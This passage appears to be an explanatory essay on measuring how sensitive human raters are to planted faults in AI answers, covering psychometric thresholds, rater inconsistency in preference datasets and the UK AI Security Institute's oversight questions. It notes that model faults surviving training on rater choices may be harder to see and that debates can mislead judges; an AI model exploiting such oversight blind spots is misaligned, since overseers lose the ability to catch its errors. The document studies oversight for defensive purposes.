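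Image researchers have used a faster method, binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds after each answer, so it can search 100 levels in about seven comparisons. But one careless answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half, whereas a staircase recovers after a few more pairs.

The choices then go into a psychometric function for each rater:

P(x) = λ + (1 − 2λ) Φ(d′(x)/√2)

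Here x is how visible the fault is, d′(x) is the rater's sensitivity to it, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The lapse rate λ is the share of obvious pairs the rater gets wrong through inattention or a misplaced click. In the simplest version, d′ is proportional to x, and the threshold is the x at which d′ reaches 0.95.

Ignoring lapses underestimates how well raters judge when they are attentive, especially on easy pairs. With a λ of 5%, a rater whose d′ is 3 chooses correctly 93% of the time, which the ordinary formula would convert to a d′ of 2.1. For a rater whose d′ is 0.95, the same λ would lower the estimate only to about 0.85.

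A staircase soon moves away from obvious faults, so the experimenter should keep mixing some in to estimate the lapse rate, λ. Even 30 obvious pairs judged without a mistake would show only that λ is probably below 10%.

### How many choices are enough?

For a rater who is right with probability p over n choices, the standard error of d′ is approximately

√2/φ(z) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. With 300 choices and 75% correct, the second factor is 0.025 and the first is 4.45, so the standard error is 0.11. The estimate is then a d′ of 0.95, plus or minus about 0.22 at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 choices the margin is 0.38, and with 1,200 it is 0.11.

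An estimate of d′ from 300 choices is precise enough to tell a good rater from a poor one, but too coarse to show whether a nearly insensitive rater perceives anything. A rater who is correct 55% of the time, for example, has a d′ of 0.18 plus or minus 0.20. If the same rater makes 300 choices with AI help and 300 without, the change in d′ must be at least about 0.31 to be statistically significant.

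A rater who spends five minutes on each pair needs 25 hours to make 300 choices, or 50 of ITU's half-hour sessions. CriticGPT's human reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each program, and at that pace one rater would need 250 hours to make 300 choices.

Measuring a group's average sensitivity takes far less of each person's time. Suppose raters' true values of d′ have a standard deviation of 0.4. Twenty raters making 300 choices each would give the average to within about 0.18, while 60 choices each would give it to within about 0.21. The extra 4,800 choices improve the estimate only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people. A developer who wants to know about raters in general should recruit more of them and reserve the long series for individual curves.

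### Do raters agree with themselves?

Showing a rater some pairs again in a later session helps separate random mistakes from lasting ones. Most preference datasets contain too few repeats for this, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two that allowed a partial check. Both contain ratings on scales that run up to 100, rather than forced choices.

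In PRISM, a set of chatbot conversations, the same person's ratings of near-duplicate exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

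When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. They interpret the inconsistency as biased toward leniency, because inconsistent raters rated harm 13 points lower on average. The rating scale could produce part of that pattern, since someone who gives nearly everything 95 or more has less room to vary between occasions than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Removing inconsistent raters would then remove moderate ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

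Planted faults would make repeated comparisons more informative, because the experimenter would know which choices were wrong. If noise is the only cause of error, a rater with 75% accuracy will repeat between 62.5% and 75% of choices, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. The repeat rate can exceed the rater's accuracy only if the rater tends to choose wrongly on some pairs, and more votes from the same person would not correct those errors.

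Memory can produce the same effect. A listener can hear the same four seconds of speech many times, but a reader may remember an error or having chosen the answer on the left. Waiting several weeks before repeating a comparison and swapping the sides of the two answers would both help. The experimenter could also put the same type of fault in a new answer, although it might be easier or harder to see there.

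Recording response times would take almost no extra work. People took longer to compare tilted bars when the differences were small, but nobody knows whether they also slow down when they overlook a fault in text. An experimenter could plant serious faults in some responses and make harmless wording changes in others, then compare response times for the faults that raters overlooked with those for the wording changes. If the times are the same, they cannot help a developer find faults that raters miss.

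### What to vary

The study should vary the subject, the length of the answers, the time allowed, the raters' expertise and the help they receive from AI. Three subjects and two levels of each other factor make 48 combinations. With 300 choices per combination, raters would make 14,400 choices, which would take 1,200 hours at five minutes each. At $100 an hour, the raters would cost $120,000, about a quarter of the price Lambert gives for a small preference data contract.

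The effect of a time limit should depend on the length of the answer. A wrong dose is harder to find in 2,000 words than in 200, and a two-minute limit may stop a rater from reaching it. The form of presentation also matters. Broukhim and colleagues compared ratings of written chatbot answers with ratings of the same answers read aloud by software. The two versions produced the same winner for only 53 of 100 prompts, although the average ratings from each group of raters were fairly reliable. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, ratings that reliable should have agreed on roughly 78% of prompts. That figure is probably too high, because the difference between two answers is harder to measure than either answer's rating.

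When text raters declared a winner, they had rated it an average of 42 points higher than the other option. For audio raters, the average gap was 28 points. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that audio raters need a smaller difference to declare a preference. But the text raters might have spread their ratings more widely across the scale. Testing both groups on pairs with planted faults could settle this, because the size of a fault does not depend on how raters use the scale.

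To test the effect of AI help, an experiment should have each rater judge some pairs with it and comparable pairs without it, and the AI should sometimes be wrong. Shi and colleagues found that the help they tested mostly made raters agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. If the AI were always right, the experiment could not distinguish this agreement from better judgment.

AI helpers also have thresholds. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, built a dataset of about 489,000 images to find the smallest change that a model can detect. In a pilot, they altered the contrast of 50 photographs in small steps. Over most of the range, people noticed changes of one to four steps, but three of 16 open models gave no sign of detecting a change at any level. The models tested are now old. The thresholds also varied more between models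 than they usually do between people, so a developer would have to test each new helper separately.

### Where planted faults fall short

Experimenters plant faults that people can think of, but a model's own faults may be different, and any that survive training on raters' choices are likely to be harder to see. A threshold measured with planted faults could therefore make oversight look more sensitive than it is.

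A better source is faults that models have made and somebody later caught, for example through a failed software test or a user complaint. The ITU similarly tells experimenters working with sound to look for real broadcast material that strains the system, and excludes artificial signals designed to break it. Experts would repair each fault with the smallest possible change and pair the repaired answer with the original. The collection would still lack any faults that nobody has caught.

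An experimenter also cannot adjust the difficulty of text in even steps. An engineer can compress the same picture to 20 evenly spaced levels, but each new fault in a text needs a new passage, and two dose errors of the same size may not be equally easy to spot. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 0 for half of the faults at one level and a d′ of 2 for the other half. The rater is right 71% of the time, and the formula gives a d′ of about 0.8 instead of the average of 1. More seriously, a reader could conclude from this value that the rater is moderately weak on every fault, when the rater cannot detect half of them. The experimenter should therefore report results for each type of fault as well as the overall curve.

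Much of what people value in an answer, such as warmth, has no agreed truth, so researchers can't introduce a change and be sure that it makes the answer worse. They could still use a triangle test, which has a right answer even for these qualities. Raters would read three replies, two from one model and one from another, and pick out the odd one. All three texts would have to be different, since raters would spot a duplicate. If raters succeed and their preferences still split evenly, the cause is taste. If they fail, the models may be too similar for them to tell apart, but only if the same raters pass a test with anchors.

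### The AI Security Institute's questions

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers much of this topic. It asks how to train a model to produce good answers when its raters know less than it does and make systematic mistakes. It assumes that someone could in theory establish how good any answer is, which suits judgments about whether a dose is correct better than judgments about whether a reply is warm. Several of the agenda's questions are hard to answer without a discrimination threshold, though it does not explicitly ask for one.

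AISI asks whether giving raters more time helps, given that they will then produce fewer judgments. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of d′, so doubling the time per judgment is worthwhile if it raises d′ by more than about 41%; otherwise, the developer should collect more quick judgments. AISI also asks whether people can learn how much time to spend on each choice, since they should decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or hopelessly hard.

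AISI also proposes pooling the judgments of several raters. To predict how much this would help, a developer needs to know how strongly the raters' errors are correlated. A study can measure this by giving several people the same pairs. If each rater has a d′ of 0.95, the pooled judgment of an unlimited number of raters would favour the better answer in 98% of pairs when their errors have a correlation of 0.1, but in only 86% when the correlation is 0.4. AISI also suggests discussion between raters, which might raise both each person's sensitivity and the correlation between their errors. ITU's rules offer a compromise by letting listeners discuss the flaws they hear during training, but not how they will each grade them.

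Giving more weight to confident raters helps only if their confidence tracks their accuracy. Psychologists measure this with meta-d′, the sensitivity that a person's confidence ratings imply. If it equals d′, the person's confidence reflects all the information behind the choice. If it is far lower, weighting votes by confidence may mostly give bold raters more influence. A debate between two AI models could supply the data if the judge rated whether each smaller claim was true, and how confident they were in that rating, before naming a winner. If the debate included claims the experimenter knew were false, the results could show which kinds of false claim mislead the judge, and not only whether the right side won.

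AISI also wants to know how well people audit AI systems for rare failures. A forced-choice test cannot answer this because it measures sensitivity, while the rarity of faults seems mainly to shift raters' criterion for reporting one. A second experiment is needed, in which raters check single answers and only about 1% contain a fault. At that rate, it takes about 3,000 judgments to observe 30 faulty answers, so results would have to be pooled across many raters. Comparing the two experiments would show whether auditors miss rare faults because they cannot see them or because they have stopped expecting them.
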